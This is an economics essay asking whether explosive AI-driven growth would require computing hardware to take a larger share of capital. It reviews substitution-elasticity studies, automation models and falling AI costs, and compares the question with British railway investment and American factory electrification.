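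Eden and Gaggl (2019), in *Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share*, offer a way to reconcile the two. Capital as a whole has not become cheaper relative to output since the 1970s, in the United States or worldwide. The fall in prices is almost entirely in information capital, whose yearly user cost in the United States dropped by about 80% from 1975. They argue that the 2014 comparison measured how easily computing, rather than capital as a whole, replaces labour. Their model reproduces the comparison's result with an elasticity of about 1.3 between information capital and labour, even if the elasticity for total capital is as low as 0.6. Both elasticities can hold because computing is a small part of total capital. In the model, cheaper computing explains about 40% of the fall in the American labour share from 1992 to 2012.

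The cross-country evidence for this is weak, however. The price data are based on the assumption that computers cost the same everywhere as in the United States, so they distinguish countries only by the share of investment that goes into computing. Countries that invest heavily in computing may also differ in many other ways. When Eden and Gaggl entered computing separately in the regression, its coefficient was about as large as its standard error, so the estimate is too imprecise to establish a link.

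Eden and Gaggl had earlier measured the American shares directly in *On the Welfare Implications of Automation* (2017). They divided capital income among types of capital by assuming that all types earn the same return. The share of national income going to information capital, which here includes software and household devices such as PCs, rose from 0.63% in 1950 to 4.1% in 2013. Labour's share fell by 6.5 percentage points over the same period, so computing gained about half of what labour lost. The rest of labour's loss went to owners of buildings and housing.

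From these shares they estimated an elasticity of about 1.4 between information capital and workers in non-routine jobs, such as managers and professionals. In their model, the fall in computing prices since 1950 eventually raises output by about 14%. Growth could be slow for six decades even with an elasticity above one, because computing started from such a small share of income.

In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Aum and Shin (2024) used data on Korean firms and their establishments to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 1.6 between software and labour, but only 0.6 between equipment and labour. Their 2022 draft reported similar figures of 1.7 and 0.5. They attribute two thirds of the fall in Korea's labour share from 1990 to 2018 to software.

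The Korean result is of limited help for a claim about computing equipment. Aum and Shin divide capital only into software and equipment, so computers presumably count as equipment, where substitution is weak. Half of software's effect on the labour share came from substitution and half from markups, because firms with good software could charge more above their costs. Higher markups reduce labour's share by raising profits, but they don't necessarily raise the income that software earns.

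### Why the estimates disagree

| Study | Capital | Other input | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bontadini and colleagues | Computers, communications equipment, software | All other inputs | 0.82 |
| Bontadini and colleagues | Same, with several inputs | Labour | 0.59 |
| Bontadini and colleagues | Software | All other inputs | 0.39 |
| Karabarbounis and Neiman | All capital | Labour | 1.2 |
| Eden and Gaggl, many countries | Computing equipment and software | Labour | 1.3 |
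| Eden and Gaggl, United States | Same, plus household devices | Non-routine labour | 1.4 |
| Aum and Shin | Software | Labour | 1.6 |
| Aum and Shin | Equipment | Labour | 0.6 |

The makeup of capital explains why a study of all capital can find weak substitution while a study of computing finds strong substitution, but not why Bontadini and colleagues, who also separate out computing, still get values below one.

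A more important difference is how the studies treat long-run trends. For their American estimate, Eden and Gaggl compare the trend in computing's income relative to non-routine wages with the trend in its quantity relative to non-routine workers. They fitted smooth trends to 47 years of data and report that the first and last years alone give virtually the same answer. This method counts everything that raised computing's share over the period as substitution, including the invention of new uses for computers. Bontadini and colleagues put such changes into the drift term and estimate the elasticity from the remaining differences in shares between industries and countries where prices moved differently.

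Their method better isolates the effect of a fall in price. Eden and Gaggl's trend may be a better guide to what happens to the share in practice, since cheap computers were probably one reason people invented new uses for them. But the next price fall might not bring as many new uses, so nobody can assume the 1.4 figure will apply to it.

How easily computers replace workers also depends on the type of labour. Haskel (2026), one of Bontadini's co-authors, sums up their finding as weak substitution for "all labour types together", so computers could still replace clerks easily while replacing few workers overall.

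Competition between firms can also make firm-level and economy-wide estimates differ. Even if no firm changes its methods, computing's share rises when firms that use a lot of it take customers from those that don't. Slides by Aum and Shin (2022) list this kind of reallocation among the leading explanations for falling labour shares. But it can't explain why their firm-level software elasticity is four times the industry-level estimate from Bontadini and colleagues. Industry data include shifts between firms in the same industry, so reallocation should make the industry estimate the higher of the two. Differences between Korea and Europe, or in how the studies measure software, may explain some of the gap, but nobody has tested this.

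The evidence on computing that existed before 2020 leans toward weak substitution in response to price alone, particularly for hardware. This conclusion relies heavily on one draft, whose estimates come from few observations and are known to be biased downward.

### What households bought

Nordhaus tested the consumer side of his theory with American spending data that begin in 1929 and cover up to 90 categories, from housing to food. He regressed the change in spending on each category on the change in its relative price. A positive coefficient means that people spend more on goods that become relatively more expensive and less on those that become cheaper, because the quantity they buy responds weakly to price.

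Pooling all the periods gave a statistically significant coefficient of 0.19, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.8. The result was strongest for 1948 to 1969, with a coefficient of 0.90. For 1990 to 2013 the coefficient was −0.17, which would mean an elasticity slightly above one, but a result that size could easily be due to chance. Among a dozen industries with good price data, the shift in spending slowed consumption growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year, and most of the slowdown came from petrol.

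By contrast, information equipment's share of spending grew by 4.7% while its relative price fell by 21.1% on average, which implies an elasticity of about 1.2. Internet services' share grew by 24.7% while their prices fell by 5.4%, but the implied elasticity of about 5 is hard to believe. Most of that growth surely came from households getting a connection for the first time, and some of the growth in computer purchases probably had the same cause. Video and photographic equipment also got cheaper but lost share. Nordhaus found no consistent pattern of elastic demand across the six information categories he examined.

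### Whether AI changes the elasticity

Nearly all of these estimates are for computers and software from before generative AI. Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates cannot capture a change in how firms combine tasks, and that AI might raise the elasticities above one.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Modeling Automation* finds that when machines get better at work they already do, labour's share can rise or fall, depending on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, but when machines take over additional tasks from people, it always falls. For example, a translation agency whose translators use dictionary software won't buy much more of it if the price halves. But if software becomes able to translate without them, money that used to go to translators will go to computing instead, and the agency's past response to dictionary prices wouldn't predict that shift.

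Earlier software also took over tasks, such as bookkeeping and typesetting. In Bontadini and colleagues' equation, such takeovers would appear mainly as drift, which was small. When they projected the shares forward using the price changes of 2011–2019, information capital's share stayed roughly flat. The reply therefore holds only if AI takes over tasks faster, or more widely, than software did between 1998 and 2019. That may well be true, but data from those years can't show whether it is.

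The first estimates for AI itself do not show it easily replacing skilled workers and their equipment. *AI Augmented Capital Skill Complementarity*, a 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, estimates that AI complements the two taken together. It also finds that AI still has a small weight in production, so the estimate reflects early adoption and could change as firms hand more work to AI.

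A further fall in labour's share of income would not show that computing's share had risen, because housing and markups have lowered labour's share before. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) nevertheless treats such a fall as the surest sign that firms are adopting AI agents.

Computing's own share of income is more informative if economists also know how its price changed. When the elasticity of substitution is below one, a chip shortage that makes computing more expensive raises its share, so a rising share during a shortage is not evidence of strong substitution. Stronger evidence would be a share that rises as the price falls in industries that use AI rather than produce it, with rented computing included. The share would also have to rise more where the price fell more, since otherwise the increase could reflect an unrelated trend. A flat share in the first few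 years would not rule out strong substitution, because firms have to reorganise before they can use AI well.

Official statistics don't yet have a suitable price for AI, so Bontadini and colleagues built a trial index from 21 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026. The price of a million tokens, the chunks of text AI companies charge for, fell from $45 to $21. After dividing by each model's score on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, they estimate that the price fell by 38.5% a year, with a 95% range of 14% to 56%. The exact rate depends on the choice of capability scale, which is fairly arbitrary. The scale gets its units from the scores assigned to two reference models, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more capability than 130. They excluded DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that launched at $1.37, treating it as a one-off shock from a new competitor.

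If all computing became cheaper at that rate relative to wages, the two cases would soon look different in the data. Under the share-change rule from Nordhaus's model, computing's share of income would go from 4% to about 10% after five years with an elasticity of 1.4, and to 1.6% with an elasticity of 0.6. If all computing got cheaper by only 10% a year, the shares would be 4.9% and 3.3%. A temporary chip shortage could produce or hide a difference of that size.

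## Whether fast growth could rest on other kinds of capital

Even if AI can replace workers easily, an economy growing by 20% a year might put most of its new capital into something other than computers. Nordhaus's model can't rule this out, because information capital is the only kind that can accumulate in it. AI might also speed up growth by getting more out of each computer, improving other machines, or providing software that runs on hardware firms already own.

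### Scarce machines and power

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, divide production into tasks that either people or machines can do. Leaving out the weights for each task's importance, output in their model is

output = Z × (sum of each task's amount^((σ − 1) ÷ σ))^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and Z is productivity from other sources. The amount of a task done is the number of machines doing it times their productivity, plus the number of workers doing it times theirs. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, so tasks are poor substitutes and each one is a "weak link". For example, a car plant with unlimited engineering designs can't make cars if nobody fits the wiring.

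They then ask what would happen if AI supplied some tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where s is the share of income those tasks earned beforehand. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by about 1% if σ is 0.3 and 2% if it is 0.5. Unlimited cognitive work of every kind, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by a little under a fifth, or by half with the higher σ. These are one-off gains. A fifth is about one year's growth at Nordhaus's threshold.

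Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, get a similar ceiling from just two sectors:

output = (τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)

P is what the physical sector produces with physical capital and labour, I is what the intelligence sector produces with AI and labour, and τ is the weight on the physical sector. If the two sectors complement each other, ρ is negative, so the term containing I shrinks to zero as I grows without limit, and output levels off at a fixed multiple of P. For example, better AI can improve a school's teaching materials, but the class still needs a teacher and a room. This ceiling on output is the same as in Jones and Tonetti's formula, with s as the intelligence sector's share of income.

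Near that ceiling, almost all extra output has to come from the physical sector, so investors would put their money there. The economy could grow by 20% a year only if its physical capacity (robots, factories and power stations) grew about that fast. Most robots and generators would lower the hardware share, and factories wouldn't affect it. Even in a one-gigawatt data centre, servers make up only 60% of the cost of ownership, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

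Physical capital has also fallen in price much more slowly than computing. Kording and Marinescu report that the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, in constant dollars. That is a decline of roughly 5% a year, and it is slowing.

But while the bottleneck holds, growth isn't explosive, so this is not yet a counterexample to the Stanford claim. It becomes one only if machines learn to do the physical work too and can then multiply quickly. By then the economy would presumably have a lot of computing, both for the cognitive work and to control the robots. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. The economy could therefore have many computers for a long time with little extra growth.

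The timing is very uncertain. Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this faster case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he or she expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to assume.

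The historical estimate behind the slower future is fragile because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to judge which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported, the estimated gap shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. The ceiling formula doesn't use these judgements, but it depends heavily on σ.

### More AI from the same hardware

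The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's report *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026). The report tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). *The Price of Progress* (2025) had earlier estimated a five- to tenfold fall each year.

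Better chips explain only a small part of this. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, an improvement of roughly 50% a year. Most of the rest has to come from better algorithms, smaller models and competition between sellers, none of which requires new equipment.

The 13-fold price fall is much steeper than the 38.5% annual fall in Bontadini and colleagues' trial index. Emberson and Roodman track the lowest price of a fixed result, whereas the trial index tracks the prices of new models at launch. A company that always buys the newest and best model therefore gets much less of the saving.

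If firms wanted a fixed amount of AI, they could soon run it on a fraction of today's hardware, and computing's share of capital would fall. Spending rises only if use grows more than 13-fold a year. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, therefore presents cheaper tokens as a problem for the boom.

So far, the leading AI companies have increased their spending anyway. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the cost of training leading models has also risen 3.5-fold a year, despite better chips. These companies are mostly paying to build more capable models and serve more customers, rather than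 to get more of last year's capability. The figures show that spending can rise while costs fall, and total US computing investment since 2023 suggests the same. But investors supply much of the money, and the figures don't show how the whole economy will respond once those investors want their returns.

Rapid improvement in computing also reduces the share of income it would need to earn for fast growth. By Nordhaus's growth equation, if all computing improved 13-fold a year, it would need to earn only about 7% of income for the economy to grow by 20% a year. Computers now earn about 3% of American private business income, on Jones and Tonetti's figures. So growth of 20% might require that share to rise by only about four percentage points, which would leave computers far from dominating the economy.

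No such growth has appeared. Either the part of computing that improves this fast is still tiny, or a 13-fold fall in the cost of a benchmark score is worth much less to the economy than 13 times as much computing, and probably both are true. A firm waiting for AI to do something harder gains little from cheaper answers to questions that AI could already answer.

The share would also have to stay at 7% while computing kept getting cheaper. If the elasticity were below one, the share would shrink and weak links would limit the gains. Jones and Tonetti think this has already been happening. Computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. With an elasticity above one, the share would climb well past 7%, in line with the Stanford prediction.

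Capital's share can stay constant even if the elasticity isn't exactly one. In Jones and Tonetti's model, better machines reduce capital's share of income, but each new task that machines take over raises it. In their middle case, where the set of tasks people do keeps shrinking but never disappears, these effects cancel and capital's share settles at about 36%. Growth still approaches 19% a year after a very long transition in the slower of their two scenarios, and becomes explosive in the faster one. The Stanford group expects explosive growth to drive capital's share toward 100%, so this result is a serious problem for the idea that some share must rise. It is less direct evidence about computers, because the model has only one kind of machine and doesn't distinguish computers from other equipment.

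### Growth from new ideas

Nordhaus assumes that all technical progress occurs in computers. An AI system that does research could instead improve other kinds of capital. A better catalyst, for example, raises a chemical plant's output without adding any servers to the plant. If research computers made up a small part of the capital stock but kept producing such improvements, output could grow quickly while the mix of capital hardly changed.

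AI might even do this with a fixed number of chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help to find still better algorithms. With computing and human labour held constant, progress in algorithms keeps accelerating if

(response of discoveries to existing algorithms) + (response of discoveries to AI capability × response of capability to algorithms) > 1

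Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change that follows from a 1% change. The first is normally well below one because past discoveries use up the easy ideas, so the loop through AI capability has to make up the difference.

Using the rough estimates available, Cunningham and colleagues find that the condition holds if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers at Anthropic report that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points that Claude gained between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, this comes to 9% per point, and the true figure is probably lower because the engineers were judging their own work. On this calculation, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but it appears to be getting stronger.

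Limited hardware may slow it even if it passes the threshold. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Some new algorithms also help only in very large models. In an extreme example that Cunningham and colleagues give, a better algorithm adds nothing to capability until more computing power is available to run it.

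A second set of loops runs through the economy. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable again. When these loops are included, the condition for acceleration is that the strengths of all the loops add up to more than one. If the algorithm loop had a strength of 0.7 and the loops through chips and data had a combined strength of 0.4, neither would be enough alone, but together they would total 1.1 and produce an acceleration. Investment in computing could thus determine whether there is an acceleration even when algorithms contribute most of the progress. Cunningham and colleagues haven't yet estimated these economic loops.

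An acceleration in AI research also needn't spread to the wider economy. AI could become extremely good at problems whose answers computers can check quickly, such as making code run faster, while improving slowly at running a hospital. Outside AI, new ideas have been getting harder to find. Kording and Marinescu cite an estimate that research productivity falls by 8–10% a year across the economy, so AI would have to offset that decline before it raised growth. Adding computers may not be enough, either. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, that millions of virtual researchers might struggle to divide up their work and combine the results.

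These are reasons to doubt that ideas alone would bring 20% growth, but they aren't reasons to think that such growth would require computers to be a large share of capital. Most discoveries also require new equipment before they raise output, but that equipment need not be computers. A breakthrough in turbines, for example, would lead firms to buy turbines. This is the strongest objection to the Stanford claim. The best reply is that automated research would itself use a great deal of computing, so it would need more computers before it produced the discoveries.

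### Value in trained models

A trained AI model is software, so its value does not count toward the hardware share. Kording and Marinescu define AI capital as the product of the chips' computing power, how fully firms use the chips, and the efficiency of the algorithms. In their model, doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles AI capital without any new hardware.

The official accounts would miss part of the shift even in their software figures, because they value in-house software at cost. If a company spends $3 billion training a model that earns $20 billion, the accounts record about $3 billion of capital, and the rest of the model's value appears only later, as profit.

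But a model can't earn anything without servers to run it, and its value may not last. In January 2025, o3 could answer hard science questions for 30 cents each. By mid-2026, customers could get equally good answers for almost nothing, so that ability was worth very little. Because models lose value so quickly, they may earn a large share of income without ever making up a large share of capital, unless a few companies stay far enough ahead to keep their prices high.

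This objection applies only to the claim about equipment. If information capital includes software, money that moves from servers to models is still invested in information capital.

### A boom in computers, then in robots

An example with invented numbers shows how computing could be essential to fast growth even if its share of capital falls during that growth. An economy starts with capital worth 100, with 4 in computers, 16 in robots and power equipment, and 80 in buildings and other structures.

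In one hypothetical scenario, AI takes over office and research work during the first five years. The value of computers grows by 30% a year, robots and power equipment by 3%, and structures by 2%. Output grows by only 3% a year because people still do the physical work. Then AI becomes able to run robots that can build more robots and power plants. Over the next five years, the value of robots and power equipment grows by 40% a year, computers by 5%, and structures by 3%. Output grows by 20% a year.

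| | Start | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Robots and power equipment | 16 | 19 | 100 |
| Buildings and other structures | 80 | 88 | 102 |
| All capital | 100 | 122 | 221 |
| Computers' share of all capital | 4% | 12% | 9% |
| Computers' share of equipment | 20% | 44% | 16% |

Computers' share of all capital triples before growth takes off and then falls by about a quarter. Their share of equipment, which is closer to the series the Stanford group uses, falls below where it started. Someone who compared only the start and year 10 of that series would conclude that capital had shifted away from computers during explosive growth, even though the value of computers had nearly quintupled.

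The mix of investment changes even more sharply. If computers lose 40% of their value a year, robots and power equipment 10%, and structures 1.5%, computers' share of investment falls from 60% in year 5 to about a third in year 6. In year 6, this could look like the end of a failed computer boom.

The order of events is an assumption. If robots need much more computing as they multiply, or if AI keeps finding profitable new uses for computing, computers could keep their share throughout. If AI becomes able to do physical work at about the same time as office work, the early peak could be small. The example does fit price trends, since robots have become cheaper far more slowly than AI, and a bottleneck that stays expensive attracts spending.

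### The version that survives

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab used similar reasoning when it left another of Nordhaus's signs, the ratio of capital to output, out of its tracker. The lab reasoned that some kinds of capital might multiply before output takes off, and that the ratio would then fall as each unit of capital produced more. The hardware share could reverse in the same way, but the lab kept it in the tracker.

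The claim that explosive growth "will necessitate" a shift toward computing equipment is therefore too strong. AI-driven growth would very likely need far more computing than exists today, because computers would have to do much of the work people do now, as in Restrepo's model. But with costs falling this fast, a much larger quantity of computing need not be a much larger share of capital. The combined share of hardware and software will still probably rise early on, while AI is spreading through office work and research and machines cannot yet do most physical work. Once growth is fast, the share could rise or fall.

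## Railways and electricity: how capital shifted and how fast economies grew

Railways in 19th-century Britain and electric motors in early 20th-century American factories changed what firms invested in. Economic historians have measured both cases closely enough to compare the shift in capital with the growth that came with it.

### The British railway boom

Britain's first major railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. In 1845, during a frenzy for railway shares, Parliament authorised about 3,000 miles of new line, roughly as much as in the previous 15 years combined. Construction followed a few years later and at its peak took 7% of GDP, or half of all investment in the economy, according to *Railway Mania*, an article from the forecasting firm FocusEconomics. By comparison, information processing equipment of every kind made up about 11.5% of American private fixed investment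 in 2025.

Two other figures are roughly in line with the 7%. The Property Chronicle puts railway investment at £44 million in 1847, which would be 7% of a GDP of about £630 million. Andrew Odlyzko, who has studied Britain's railway manias, puts investment in those of the 1840s and 1860s at 15–20% of GDP, presumably in total for each mania. Three years near the peak rate would add up to about 20%. The claim that railways took half of all investment is less certain, because it also depends on an estimate of everything else the country was building.

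Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, reports that the railways' capital stock equalled 30% of Britain's GDP by 1855. If Britain's buildings, machines and other produced capital were together worth two to three times GDP, railways made up 10–15% of the total. Their share of capital income was smaller. Railway profits averaged 2.1% of GDP between 1850 and 1870, or about 5% of all capital income if capital earned 40% of GDP, the weight used in the British growth estimates that Crafts cites.

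British GDP grew by 1.7% a year from 1780 to 1831, 2.4% from 1831 to 1873, and 2.1% from 1873 to 1899. Growth was 0.7 percentage points faster in the period that includes the railway boom than in the half-century before it, but railways account for only part of the difference.

### What steam and railways added

To find out how large a part, Crafts used growth accounting, which divides an economy's growth into the contributions of labour, of each kind of capital, and of greater efficiency. For one kind of capital,

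contribution to growth = its share of national income × growth of that capital

This is one term of the growth equation in Nordhaus's model, applied to historical data. Crafts measures capital per worker, so the results are contributions to the growth of output per worker. He also adds a term for improvements in the technology itself:

contribution of better technology = the industry's output ÷ GDP × growth of the industry's efficiency

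From 1850 to 1870, railway capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year. Railway capital earned 2.1% of national income, so this increase contributed 0.12 percentage points a year to economic growth. Railways' output was equal to 4% of GDP and their efficiency grew by 3.5% a year, which contributed another 0.14 points, for a total of 0.26 points a year.

| Britain, yearly averages | 1830–50 | 1850–70 | 1870–1910 |
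|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of railway capital per worker | 22.8% | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| Railway profits as a share of GDP | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Points of growth from railway capital | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Points of growth from railway efficiency | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Points of growth from stationary steam engines | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Points of growth from all steam technology | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

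The first column is the most useful for the Stanford claim. Railway capital per worker grew by more than 20% a year for two decades, increasing about sixtyfold. This added only 0.14 percentage points to yearly growth because railways earned such a small share of national income.

Stationary steam engines, which drove pumps and mills, had an even slower effect. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam didn't match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5% of the capital stock. Early engines used too much coal to be worth buying in many places. Where coal was cheap, a textile mill paid £20.40 a year for each horsepower of steam in 1830, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Over the same period, steam engines' share of national income rose from about 0.5% to 2.2%.

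Steam power therefore gained income share as it got cheaper, as computing would if the elasticity of substitution were above one. But this comparison, like Eden and Gaggl's trend for American computers, includes the effect of new uses for the technology as well as the response to its price.

Crafts's figures don't show how much slower Britain would have grown without steam. Investors would have put some of the money into canals or water mills instead, and nobody knows how much those would have added. The method also leaves out spillovers, which are gains in other industries that the owners of engines and railways weren't paid for. Crafts accepts earlier historians' arguments that spillovers were negligible before 1850, but they may have been much larger afterwards, when better engines helped manufacturers to concentrate in large towns. Even if spillovers tripled steam's contribution in its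 best period, it would come to just over one percentage point a year. Measured by the same method, without spillovers, information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year in the United States from 1974 to 1990, more than steam ever did in Britain.

In *Total factor productivity growth on Britain's railways, 1852-1912*, Crafts, Mills and Mulatu found that the railways' own productivity growth also slowed between 1850 and 1870, then settled at about 1.1% a year. They blame part of the poor performance on managers, who faced little competition. In his earlier paper, Crafts points out that steam had no equivalent of Moore's Law, the long run of rapid improvement in computer chips.

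### Electric motors in American factories

American factories switched from steam engines to electric motors over about 30 years. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), electric motors made up just under 5% of the power capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

These are shares of horsepower, and they exaggerate the change in the makeup of capital. A motor costs far less than the machines and buildings around it. Devine estimates that driving the machinery, including equipment, energy and upkeep, made up less than a tenth of production costs, and probably about a twentieth. Factories also installed more horsepower than they needed at any one time, because a motor driving a single machine has to be large enough for that machine's peak load. A motor shared by ten machines only has to handle their average load, plus a safety margin,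 because they rarely all run at full power together. Giving each machine its own motor often required five to seven times as much capacity.

The table combines the motor figures with growth rates calculated from the production and national output series in Devine's article. The national output periods (1900 to 1910 and so on) are a year later than the others.

| United States | 1899–1909 | 1909–19 | 1919–29 |
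|---|---|---|---|
| Motors' share of factory power at end of decade | 25% | 53% | 78% |
| Manufacturing output, growth a year | 4.7% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| Manufacturing capital, growth a year | 6.4% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Manufacturing output per hour, growth a year | 1.3% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| National output, growth a year | 4.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |

National output grew by about 3.2% a year from 1890 to 1930 and by 3.4% a year over the next four decades, and neither rate looks anything like explosive growth. Because the economy was already in a slump in 1930, the first figure is a little too low and the second a little too high.

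Manufacturing changed sharply after 1919. For the two decades before that, capital had grown faster than output, while output per hour rose slowly. In the 1920s, output per hour grew more than four times as fast as before, while capital hardly grew. Economists have studied at length why this acceleration came 40 years after the first factory motors.

### Why the gains waited for new factories

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long metal shaft hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, regardless of the order of the work. The whole system turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop an entire room.

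Devine describes three stages of electrification. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor that turned the same shaft. From the 1890s, some divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Finally, owners put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. This arrangement, called unit drive, became common only after the First World War.

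Direct energy savings remained small. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but energy was only 0.5–3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of total costs. The larger gain came from rearranging the factory. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, which shortened the distance materials travelled. With no shafts overhead, cranes could move heavy parts anywhere in the building. Workers had better light and could control the speed of each machine, and a faulty motor stopped one machine instead of a whole room.

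An owner couldn't get most of these benefits by buying a motor for an old building. David (1990), in *The Dynamo & the Computer*, used this history to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. He attributed the slow change in factories mainly to the fact that the old steam-era plants still worked. Replacing them was rarely profitable, so the change had to wait until firms needed new buildings. David writes that it also required "a cadre of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers", who could learn the details only by building many kinds of plant (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*).

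Devine also describes two practical obstacles to adopting electric motors. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and had to redesign them for motors. And in 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, which many small firms couldn't afford to do. By 1919, power companies supplied the electricity for 57% of factories' motor capacity.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after three decades of growth below 1% a year. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Across the whole private economy, though, productivity rose by about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year.

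Electricity wasn't the only cause. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that this gave firms a reason to hire more carefully and keep workers longer, which suited the new factories. National averages can't separate the two causes, but comparing factories within one state helps because they faced similar labour markets. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, collected records of North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926 and found that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that didn't. More ambitious owners may have electrified first, so their ambition could explain some of the difference.

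Growth accounting suggests that little of the surge came from the motors as capital. Motor capacity in factories rose from 15.6 million horsepower in 1919 to 33.8 million in 1929, or 8% a year, according to figures compiled in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. Even if motors earned a tenth of factories' income, which is probably too high, they contributed only 0.8 percentage points a year to output growth. Most of the surge therefore came from reorganising production, which growth accounting counts as efficiency.

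The new electrified factories needed less capital for each unit of output. They had no heavy shafts hanging from the roof, so their walls could be lighter. Materials moved through faster, so the same machines produced more. The ratio of capital to output fell during the 1920s in all but two of 17 industry groups, and David and Wright found that it fell most where factories had electrified most.

### Electricity and information technology compared

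Economists call steam, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, apply the term to a technology that spreads to most industries, keeps improving, and makes it easier to invent other things. They date the electricity era from 1894, when electricity reached 1% of horsepower in the median industry, and the information technology era from 1971, when information technology reached 1% of the median industry's capital stock.

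Their evidence suggests that electricity spread faster and more evenly than information technology. Its spread through factories had levelled off by about 1930, whereas computers and software were still gaining share in 2001, 30 years into the computer era. Some industries had hardly adopted them before 1985. Information technology improved far more, however. Relative to consumer prices, electricity became about ten times cheaper over the 20th century, while computers became about 10,000 times cheaper in 40 years. These figures overstate the gap, because the electricity figure is the price of a kilowatt-hour and leaves out improvements in motors. Patents and trademarks rose in both eras, but more strongly in the computer era.

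Growth in output per hour was lower in both eras than in the decades just before them. Firms paid for new equipment and learned to use it long before they got much in return. The slowdown that accompanied computers had begun more than a decade before 1971, so computers can't have started it.

Jovanovic and Rousseau also conclude that information technology makes up a smaller share of the capital stock than electrical machinery did at the same stage. Their data don't really support this, because the figure for computers is a share of the value of capital, while the figure for motors is a share of horsepower. If powering machinery accounted for about a twentieth of production costs, motors were probably a modest share of the value of factory capital too. The shift toward computers could therefore well have been larger in value.

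### What follows for explosive growth

Railways may have taken half of British investment in the late 1840s, while the economy grew by 2–3% a year. Even if their share was somewhat lower, the shift of capital was very large and growth was ordinary. So a large shift of capital isn't enough to show that explosive growth is coming.

This history is consistent with Nordhaus's model. Growth in his simulation passed 20% a year at about the time capital earned 80% of income, but British railways never averaged more than 2.7% of income in any of Crafts's periods. At a share that small, the model also predicts ordinary growth. Railways replaced canals and wagons, whereas AI might replace workers in most kinds of job. If so, the evidence for a growth explosion has to come from what AI can do in place of workers, because a rise of a few points in computing's share of capital would look much the same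 whether or not an explosion was coming.

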